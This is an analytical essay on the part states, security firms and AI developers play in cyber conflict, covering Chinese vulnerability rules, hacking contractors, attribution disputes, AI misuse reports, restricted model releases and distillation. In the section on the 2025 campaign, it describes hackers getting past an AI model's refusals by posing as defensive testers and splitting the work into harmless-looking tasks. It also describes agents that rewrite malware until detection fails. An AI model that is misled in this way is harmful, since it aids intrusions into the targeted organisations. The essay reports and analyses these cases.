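Complete separation is often impractical. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, point out that when a government buys an ordinary commercial service, the company may be able to separate military work from other customers' work only at the level of individual users. Virtual barriers can stop one customer from reading another's files, but both customers' data may still be on the same machine if a missile hits it. Armies also want the scale and advanced chips of commercial clouds. Just Security suggests that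 armies that can't have separate buildings should at least avoid data centres that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

An attacker also has to know about the separation and believe it is real. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack would cause, because an attacker must take foreseeable harm into account. But companies keep the locations of military work secret for good reason, and they don't always know what their customers are running. According to The Intercept, Google executives worried that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud.

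The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a secure electronic marker that would identify the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations as protected, much as a red cross does on a building. A prototype was ready in July 2026. The emblem could help a hacker who wants to obey the law avoid a hospital's server, but it would not solve the problem of a data centre that a hospital shares with an army.

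Physical defences are expensive. UNIDIR notes that large data centres are hard to hide and not built to withstand military attack. By September 2026 the United Arab Emirates was considering putting data centres underground, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

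## Do companies in China and Russia play the same part?

Chinese and Russian companies also track foreign hackers and sell protection abroad, and Chinese developers train some of the strongest openly available AI models. But it is hard to find a company in either country that has openly refused its government. Some private firms there hack for the state under contract. American agencies use contractors and buy hacking tools too, so a Chinese hacking contractor is better compared with an American defence contractor than with Google or Microsoft.

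### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 China published regulations on software vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, explain that companies doing business in China, including foreign ones, must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Reporting is voluntary in the United States. China also bars researchers from publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and requires them to coordinate with the company and the ministry if they want to publish anything before a patch exists.

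The deadline matters because patches take longer to write. Mandiant found that about nine days passed between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, the ministry would know about a flaw for roughly a week before customers could patch it.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, can obtain the reports, although it doesn't receive them directly under the regulations. The industry ministry must share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners are supposed to build the information into security products. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and Topsec, an army contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

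State Security also runs its own vulnerability database, which had 151 partner companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Top-tier partners must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Other tiers have smaller quotas. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the agency receives at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year if all the companies meet their quotas.

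Several findings suggest that Chinese hackers benefit from this system. In 2017 Recorded Future concluded from a statistical analysis that State Security was probably delaying the publication of serious vulnerabilities and passing them to its hackers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that groups in China were using more zero-days (vulnerabilities with no patch yet) and called the new rule a likely cause. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022.

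None of this evidence shows that a particular flaw reported under the rule was later used in an intrusion. Recorded Future's analysis predates the rule, Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the restrictions on publishing before a patch could explain some of the fall in publications. Chinese groups had shared vulnerabilities before the rule. Vanderlee (2022), in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, told a US congressional commission that several of them had used the same exploit in early 2021, before a patch was available. The industry ministry's database might help Chinese security companies detect attacks sooner, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies see all the reports.

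Companies have not always put the state first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a program used in millions of systems, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

China also tries to keep its researchers' discoveries within the country. Chinese teams used to excel at Pwn2Own, a contest in Vancouver that pays hackers to break into fully updated products. In 2017 the police ministry barred researchers from travelling to such contests, and a domestic one, the Tianfu Cup, began the following year. War on the Rocks found that a few elite researchers make many of the discoveries and work for the companies that send the Ministry of State Security the most vulnerabilities.

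### i-Soon and the market for intrusions

In February 2024 an unknown person published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days discovered at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lawfare reported that employees believed provincial security offices passed the exploits on to contractors. This is weaker evidence than a record of a transfer, but the employees worked in the industry that would have received the exploits.

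i-Soon's customers included the police, State Security and the army. American prosecutors later counted at least 43 government bureaus that had worked with the company, Courthouse News reported, and said that it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The leaked files name 14 governments as targets and give a price of $55,000 for Vietnam's economy ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

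Competition between contractors kept prices down. In July 2022 two i-Soon contractors complained that prospective clients were offering only 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month ($9,700 to $11,100), too little to make a profit. Their own price of 100,000 yuan had become hard to get. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, says in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024) that the government's demand for particular targets drives this competition.

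Officials ordered some of the intrusions. In other cases, the hackers chose the target themselves and then tried to sell the stolen information to the government, according to the indictment that Fortune (2025) described. An intrusion that looks like state policy may therefore have begun with a contractor hoping to sell what it stole. This also complicates the question of China's legal responsibility, because a ministry that buys stolen data has not necessarily ordered the theft.

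An early analysis, SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, left open whether the files were genuine, though they matched what security companies already knew. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers, which supports the general picture the files give. The Justice Department's indictment alleges that the two ministries used private companies to hide their own involvement. It also suggests that the leak was incomplete, because it alleges that i-Soon hacked American federal and state bodies, while journalists who first reviewed the files saw no sign of a successful intrusion in a NATO country.

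Other contractors have worked on a larger scale. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices that hackers at the Beijing company Integrity Technology Group were using for the state, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized domains belonging to hackers employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei, whose victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate (Justice Department, 2026).

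The Nanjing company's software infected home routers and security cameras around the world and made attacks appear to come from them. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026) reported that the company's main customers were State Security and the army, but that it also had customers outside the Chinese government. Some of its hackers were former army employees who used their connections to win contracts, according to CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*. Both of the company's main programs stopped working because they depended on the seized domains, though investigators had been following the group since 2018.

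### Chinese accusations against American agencies

Chinese security companies also attribute intrusions. In 2020 Qihoo 360, which makes widely used antivirus software, accused the CIA of spying on important Chinese industries for 11 years. Qihoo 360's *The CIA Hacking Group (APT-C-39) Conducts Cyber-Espionage Operation on China's Critical Industries* relies mainly on Vault 7, a collection of documents about CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The company reported that code and technical details from the intrusions matched the documents, and that the hackers had used the tools long before the leak, according to Computing's *CIA was behind 11-year cyber campaign against China, claims Qihoo 360*. The early dates are the strongest part of this evidence, because anyone could have imitated the tools after the leak.

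Such accusations were still unusual in 2022, when Pangu Lab tied a backdoor to the NSA. It was only the second Chinese security company to publicly blame an American intelligence agency, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Company Outs U.S. Cyber Espionage and Sends a Message*.

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and defence research. Lina Lau, an Australian researcher, collected the evidence from several Chinese reports, including Qihoo 360's, and SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* summarises it. The Chinese investigators linked 41 hacking tools to the NSA, 23 of which were about 97 per cent similar to tools leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. They reported that the intruders used American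 English keyboards and worked on weekdays, but not on Memorial Day or Independence Day. They also reported that one intruder forgot to edit a script, and the error message showed a folder name that the investigators associated with the NSA.

Mandiant used similar kinds of evidence to identify Unit 61398, but it also released thousands of technical indicators that other defenders could check against their own systems. A careful impostor could have used the Shadow Brokers' tools, which had been public for years by 2022, and avoided working on American holidays. The accusation is plausible because the NSA spies on foreign military research, but Lau noted that no independent source had verified it.

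SentinelOne, an American security company, found that until 2023 Chinese reports of American hacking mostly recycled leaked American documents, and that some companies coordinated the timing of their reports with government agencies and state media. Global Times, a state newspaper, mentioned the NSA twice in 2021 and linked it to hacking 24 times in 2022. In 2023 the paper carried allegations that the United States had hacked an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan, but nobody published the report they were supposedly based on. SentinelOne suspects that secrecy laws prevent Chinese companies from releasing technical data.

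Antiy, a Chinese security company, replied that SentinelOne had narrowed the meaning of "evidence" to distract from what the leaks revealed about American spying. The leaks are good evidence of the tools that American agencies had, but much weaker evidence that those agencies carried out a particular intrusion years later.

In a 2024 report, the virus response centre also misrepresented research by two American companies, ThreatMon and Trellix, to argue that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no link to the Chinese state (Weber, 2025, *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*). A Chinese diplomat repeated this claim at the United Nations.

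Weber also observes that China usually denies or ignores accusations from countries such as Japan or Germany, but makes counter-accusations when the United States joins in. It did so again after the seizures of August 2026, when a foreign ministry spokesman cited an alleged NSA attack on China's National Time Service Center (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

### Kaspersky

The Russian security company Kaspersky has published much more detailed research on suspected Western operations. In February 2015 it described the Equation Group, which could hide malicious code in a hard drive's built-in software, where reformatting the disk would not remove it. Kaspersky noted the group's links to Stuxnet but did not name the NSA, which most experts believe the group belongs to. Kaspersky has also reported on groups that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, such as Turla,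 but it usually describes these groups only as Russian-speaking.

Kaspersky's reports can ruin operations. In March 2018 the company exposed Slingshot, a spying program that infected computers in the Middle East and Africa through their routers. CyberScoop later reported, citing American officials, that the US military had been using it against Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

Kaspersky has sometimes been more cautious than the Russian state. In June 2023 it announced that it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones, but did not say who was responsible. On the same day the FSB accused the NSA of the attack and Apple of helping, which Apple denied.

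American officials worried mainly about Kaspersky's products. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and sends suspicious ones back to its maker. In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on an employee's home computer. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had copied such files while detecting Equation Group malware, but said the company had deleted them and shared them with nobody.

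That September the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software in the United States, and from updating existing customers' copies after 29 September. The department argued that Russia could force Kaspersky to hand over data or install malicious code, but published no proof that this had happened. Kaspersky had moved some customers' data to Switzerland to reassure them, but its staff and owners in Russia were still subject to Russian law.

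The Russian state has shown its power over people in this industry. In 2016 the authorities arrested Ruslan Stoyanov, who investigated cybercrime for Kaspersky, and a court later sentenced him to 14 years in prison for treason. Ilya Sachkov, founder of the security company Group-IB, received the same sentence in 2023. Russia also has hacking contractors. Files leaked from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company, describe tools it was developing for the armed forces and intelligence services.

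The Russian or Chinese government could make the Commerce Department's argument about Microsoft, because its products also have deep access to computers and it must obey American law. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

### Chinese AI developers and the state

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to ensure that the output reflects "core socialist values". Many must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. A 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work.

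Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, sees little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, although their interests do not always match the party's. The party sets long-term strategy, and under a policy called military-civil fusion it speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the army. Segal thinks this stable relationship gives China an advantage over the United States. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, quotes a stronger view from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

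Chinese companies have good reason not to anger the Communist Party. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Regulators later fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in a competition case.

#### Military use

Chinese military researchers use domestic AI models, but this does not show how far the developers cooperate. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was supporting military and intelligence operations. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the army and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the allegations. An army laboratory can download DeepSeek's models without asking the company. Chinese military researchers had already built a tool in the same way from a model published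 by Meta, an American company.

#### Why developers give their models away

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download, alter and run the models. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski reports that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led a ranking of such open models in April 2026. Researchers in Montreal have trained a version of Alibaba's model Qwen on 20 African languages. Rohozinski considers open release a form of statecraft. It gives other countries an alternative to American services whose terms an American president can change.

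He makes a good case that Beijing benefits, but this doesn't establish that Beijing made the decision. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so by letting other people run their models they gain users they could not serve themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that publishing research helps the company attract talented staff. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. In 2025 it sold access to Qwen3-Max without releasing the weights, which looks more like a business decision than obedience to a national policy of openness.

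#### Friction over chips and sales

The state and the companies have disagreed about chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that after repeated technical failures DeepSeek went back to chips from the American company Nvidia for training. Officials also discouraged technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that many of the companies wanted.

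Founders may also want to leave China. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. The following month, China's commerce ministry began investigating whether the deal complied with export controls. Two other developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have outside shareholders who expect a return.

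#### Does the quasi-sovereign question arise?

Chinese technology companies have aims of their own, but the state can block a sale, restrict their chips or detain their executives, and they have little chance of stopping it in court. There is no public record of a Chinese developer trying to limit the army's use of its models, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Some may have objected privately, since a public dispute would be dangerous, so the lack of open disputes does not prove that they always agree with the state.

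Chinese AI developers could have more power abroad than at home, but releasing their models openly limits it. A foreign ministry that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers can keep using it even if Alibaba or the Chinese government objects, although it may not receive the next version. A customer that uses a model through the developer's servers is more exposed, because the company can close the account and Beijing can order it to do so.

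## What do AI developers already do in conflicts between states?

American AI developers already use, in some form, all four of the powers that Microsoft and Google have used in cyber conflict. They identify state-backed hackers who misuse their models and disrupt the hackers' operations by closing their accounts. They also give selected defenders early access to models that are good at finding vulnerabilities and withhold those models from everyone else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about this work, so much of the evidence comes from one company describing its own actions.

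### What an AI developer can see

A security company usually learns of an intrusion from traces on the victim's computers. When hackers use an AI model, its developer can see their requests, and these may reveal which organisations they plan to attack, what programs they want and what they have already stolen. The developer may therefore know about a target before the break-in succeeds.

An AI developer can no longer monitor hackers who switch to another company's model or run an open one on their own servers. Others reach American models through resellers, which open accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that hid its users' requests by using a service with "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't keep the content. In another case, criminals attacked several organisations over about three weeks using access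 credentials stolen from a paying customer.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. Over ten days the company closed the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

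Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the hackers got round this by pretending to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests, and by dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

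The model was unreliable at hacking. Its results included passwords that didn't work and public information described as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic could examine the requests, so it was in a good position to know what Claude had done. Its attribution is harder to assess. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state, but the report did not explain why. The security blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that the report contained no technical indicators that other investigators could use, unlike Mandiant's report on Unit 61398. The blogger also asked why Chinese spies would use an American service when many Chinese models were available. Perhaps Claude was better at the work, and the group accepted the risk of losing its accounts.

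### The Russia-linked group of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most detailed espionage case is about a group it calls GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The hackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They also took over WhatsApp accounts, and their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

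Anthropic gave more reasons for this attribution than it had in 2025. One operator was a Russian speaker, and the group's methods and targets matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the Russian SVR group behind the SolarWinds intrusion. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) adds that Microsoft had linked the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi to a part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft published its findings in July, so Anthropic could have read them before reaching its own conclusion, which makes the companies' agreement helpful but not fully independent evidence.

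The group had built a system of AI agents that checked whether security products were detecting its malicious software. If so, the agents rewrote the software and tested it until it went undetected. A signature like the one Microsoft wrote for FoxBlade is much less useful if hackers can automatically produce a new version soon afterwards. Anthropic wrote only that able hackers could "at least in theory" evade detection faster than defenders could update it. Defences that don't depend on signatures, such as controlled folder access, should remain more effective.

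AI also makes the scale of an operation a weaker clue to who is behind it. In 2010, scale had made Google's engineers suspect a government. Anthropic now reports that lone hackers and small criminal groups have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a group that included undergraduates at a Chinese university and used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. An investigator who saw only the results might have assumed that an intelligence service had found them.

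Closing accounts, like seizing domains, doesn't stop users from coming back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude access to virus researchers at civilian and military institutions in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The operator was back within days. The case didn't involve hacking, but hackers can use the same resellers.

### What Google and OpenAI publish

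Google can learn more than Anthropic about how hackers use AI because it makes the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at victims' organisations. Through those investigations, it can find out when hackers use other companies' AI. In 2025, Google reported that APT28, a GRU group, had used malware in Ukraine that requested commands from Qwen, Alibaba's open model. No American developer could have stopped this by closing an account for its own model.

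The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. According to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the report found that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. In the November edition, Google reported that hackers were moving from simple requests to systems in which several AI agents work on their own. Anthropic had described the same change, and Google's report makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to Claude. Like many security reports, Google's is also advertising. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) introduces the November findings together with a security product based on Gemini.

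OpenAI started earlier, announcing with Microsoft in February 2024 that it had closed accounts belonging to five state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used its models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. But OpenAI's reports are less useful to other investigators. Martin contrasts them with Anthropic's September report, which analysed several campaigns in depth and included technical indicators.

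Martin also points out that Anthropic's report gave no overall figures on misuse. Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That total covers every kind of cyber misuse, not only state-backed hacking.

The selection of cases may be skewed in the same way as in Western security companies' reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so any use by their intelligence services breaks its rules. An American agency can be a paying customer, and its hacking would not necessarily appear in a report about misuse.

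These reports are also voluntary. David Agranovich, who once led work on Russia at the US National Security Council and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the September cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned that companies would stop publishing such findings unless someone rewarded or required disclosure.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

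On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone with access could have used it to look for such flaws to exploit, so Anthropic limited access to organisations that would use the model for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

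Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 2 June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). After several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, the company then invited about 150 more organisations.

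Anthropic chose the participants and set the conditions for joining. All eleven named partners are based in the United States, and none is a government. The choice was reasonable if the aim was to repair the most widely used software quickly, because these companies make or maintain much of it. A repair to Windows or Linux also protects users in Europe, India and China once they install it. But until then, the partners know about weaknesses in software used by foreign governments that those governments don't know about. China's 48-hour rule gives the Chinese state a similar head start by law.

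In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction because he expected such abilities to spread soon. OpenAI later took a similar approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), in September 2026 it planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

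The US government later also had a say in who could use these models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that a successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time under American export controls, and that some US organisations regained access after the government approved it.

The head start was also short. On 30 September 2026, less than six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a Chinese rival as dangerous. But if its conclusion is right, withholding Mythos gave defenders only a few months to repair their software before a comparable open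 model was available.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

Project Glasswing dealt with mistakes in particular programs, which their makers can repair. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with a more fundamental flaw. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers verify who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a much better method for solving one of these problems, every program that relies on it becomes weaker. Everyone then has to move to cryptography based on different mathematics, because a company can't fix the weakness by patching its own product.

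On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affected some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

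The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how these seemingly mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies' statement three days later was partly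 meant to calm people. The White House promoted it alongside one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

Outsiders cannot check the discovery without the details, but the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The news site Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

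Secrecy has a clear justification here, because replacing cryptography takes years and publishing the methods would help anyone who has stored intercepted messages or can attack systems that still use the old cryptography. Anthropic has been more open when the danger was smaller. In July it published improved attacks on two algorithms because neither attack affected systems in use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

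But the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A government that knows about a weakness before other states do could exploit it while they are still exposed. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, and by urging a rapid change it makes the weakness less useful to itself. Other governments still have to trust that the United States is putting defence first. Governments that the NSA didn't brief know only that a weakness exists and which standards to adopt.

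In their statement, the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### The dispute over distillation

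Some foreign laboratories have been training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Many developers routinely do this with their own models, but Chinese developers are accused of doing it to American models on a huge scale, through fraudulent accounts and against the terms of service.

OpenAI has complained about this since early 2025. Anthropic published its first accusations in February 2026, and in a September report it accused seven Chinese companies. It attributed the campaigns with high confidence and gave figures for five of them. The periods differ in length, so the last column shows a daily average calculated from Anthropic's minimum totals.

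| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

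The other two companies were SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of conversations with Claude from data sellers, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company. The companies were especially interested in Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before answering, because it is especially useful for training. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

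Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. As a result, Anthropic received information that those customers had never meant to give an American company. An AI developer can evidently obtain another state's secrets this way without trying to. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army according to Anthropic, submitted surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another request exposed working login details for a Russian government database. The report says that Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but not whether it shared this material.

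#### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, three American security agencies, including the NSA, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The advisory gave the accusation the government's authority, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies could have relied on them.

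Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters reported in November. They were right, and distillation is not in itself illegal. American developers are also poorly placed to object to all unauthorised copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. But the Chinese reply does not address the more serious allegations of false identities, stolen payment cards and the secret transfer of customers' data.

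It is also unclear how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a developer could gain a lot from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This shows that distillation can be effective, but not how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it.

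#### Can a developer stop it?

Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and can require users to prove their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures have reduced the problem but also moved some of it to other accounts and models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool of accounts. Zhipu gave up trying to obtain hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and turned to two models with weaker safeguards, an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

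Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not open to the public, so restricting access seems to protect a particular model well. But a rival can still learn similar skills from another company's model, which makes one American company's restrictions less useful if another's models are easier to copy.

### How the position differs from Microsoft's in Ukraine

In 2022 Microsoft supplied Ukraine with its Defender security software, which was of little use to Russian hackers except for testing their wipers. An AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, however, is useful to both attackers and defenders. GTG-20006 used Claude to spy on Ukraine, while the Glasswing partners used a stronger version to repair software. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the Chinese campaign of 2025.

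The developer therefore has to judge whether each customer is attacking or defending, though requests from attackers and defenders can look identical. GTG-1002 exploited this when it pretended to be testing its targets' defences. Refusing more requests would stop more attackers, but it would also turn away more of the security staff who need the model.

An AI developer decides in peacetime which capabilities to build and who may use them, whereas Microsoft made its main decisions after an invasion had made clear who the aggressor was. Rivals of the developer's home state may also see the model itself as a threat. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that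 anyone had used either model against China.

AI developers are also targets, as Google and FireEye were before them. But their most valuable asset, the weights of their models, is unusually easy to use once stolen. A state that copied the weights would have the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. It could run the model on its own computers, without an account that the developer could close, and could train away the safeguards.

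Spies and thieves have already targeted AI developers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI computing systems to benefit China. Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

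### How well can the developers protect their models?

On 4 December 2026, the day before the joint statement on cryptography, the Financial Times reported on security reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the newspaper said the companies' systems were highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and that a theft could lead to catastrophic misuse.

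The reviews used a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. It measures how well a developer can protect its model weights from theft. At each level, the developer should probably be able to stop a more capable kind of attacker:

1. Level 1: amateurs.
2. Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with limited resources.
3. Level 3: organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees.
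4. Level 4: most routine operations by the leading state hacking services.
5. Level 5: most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable of those services.

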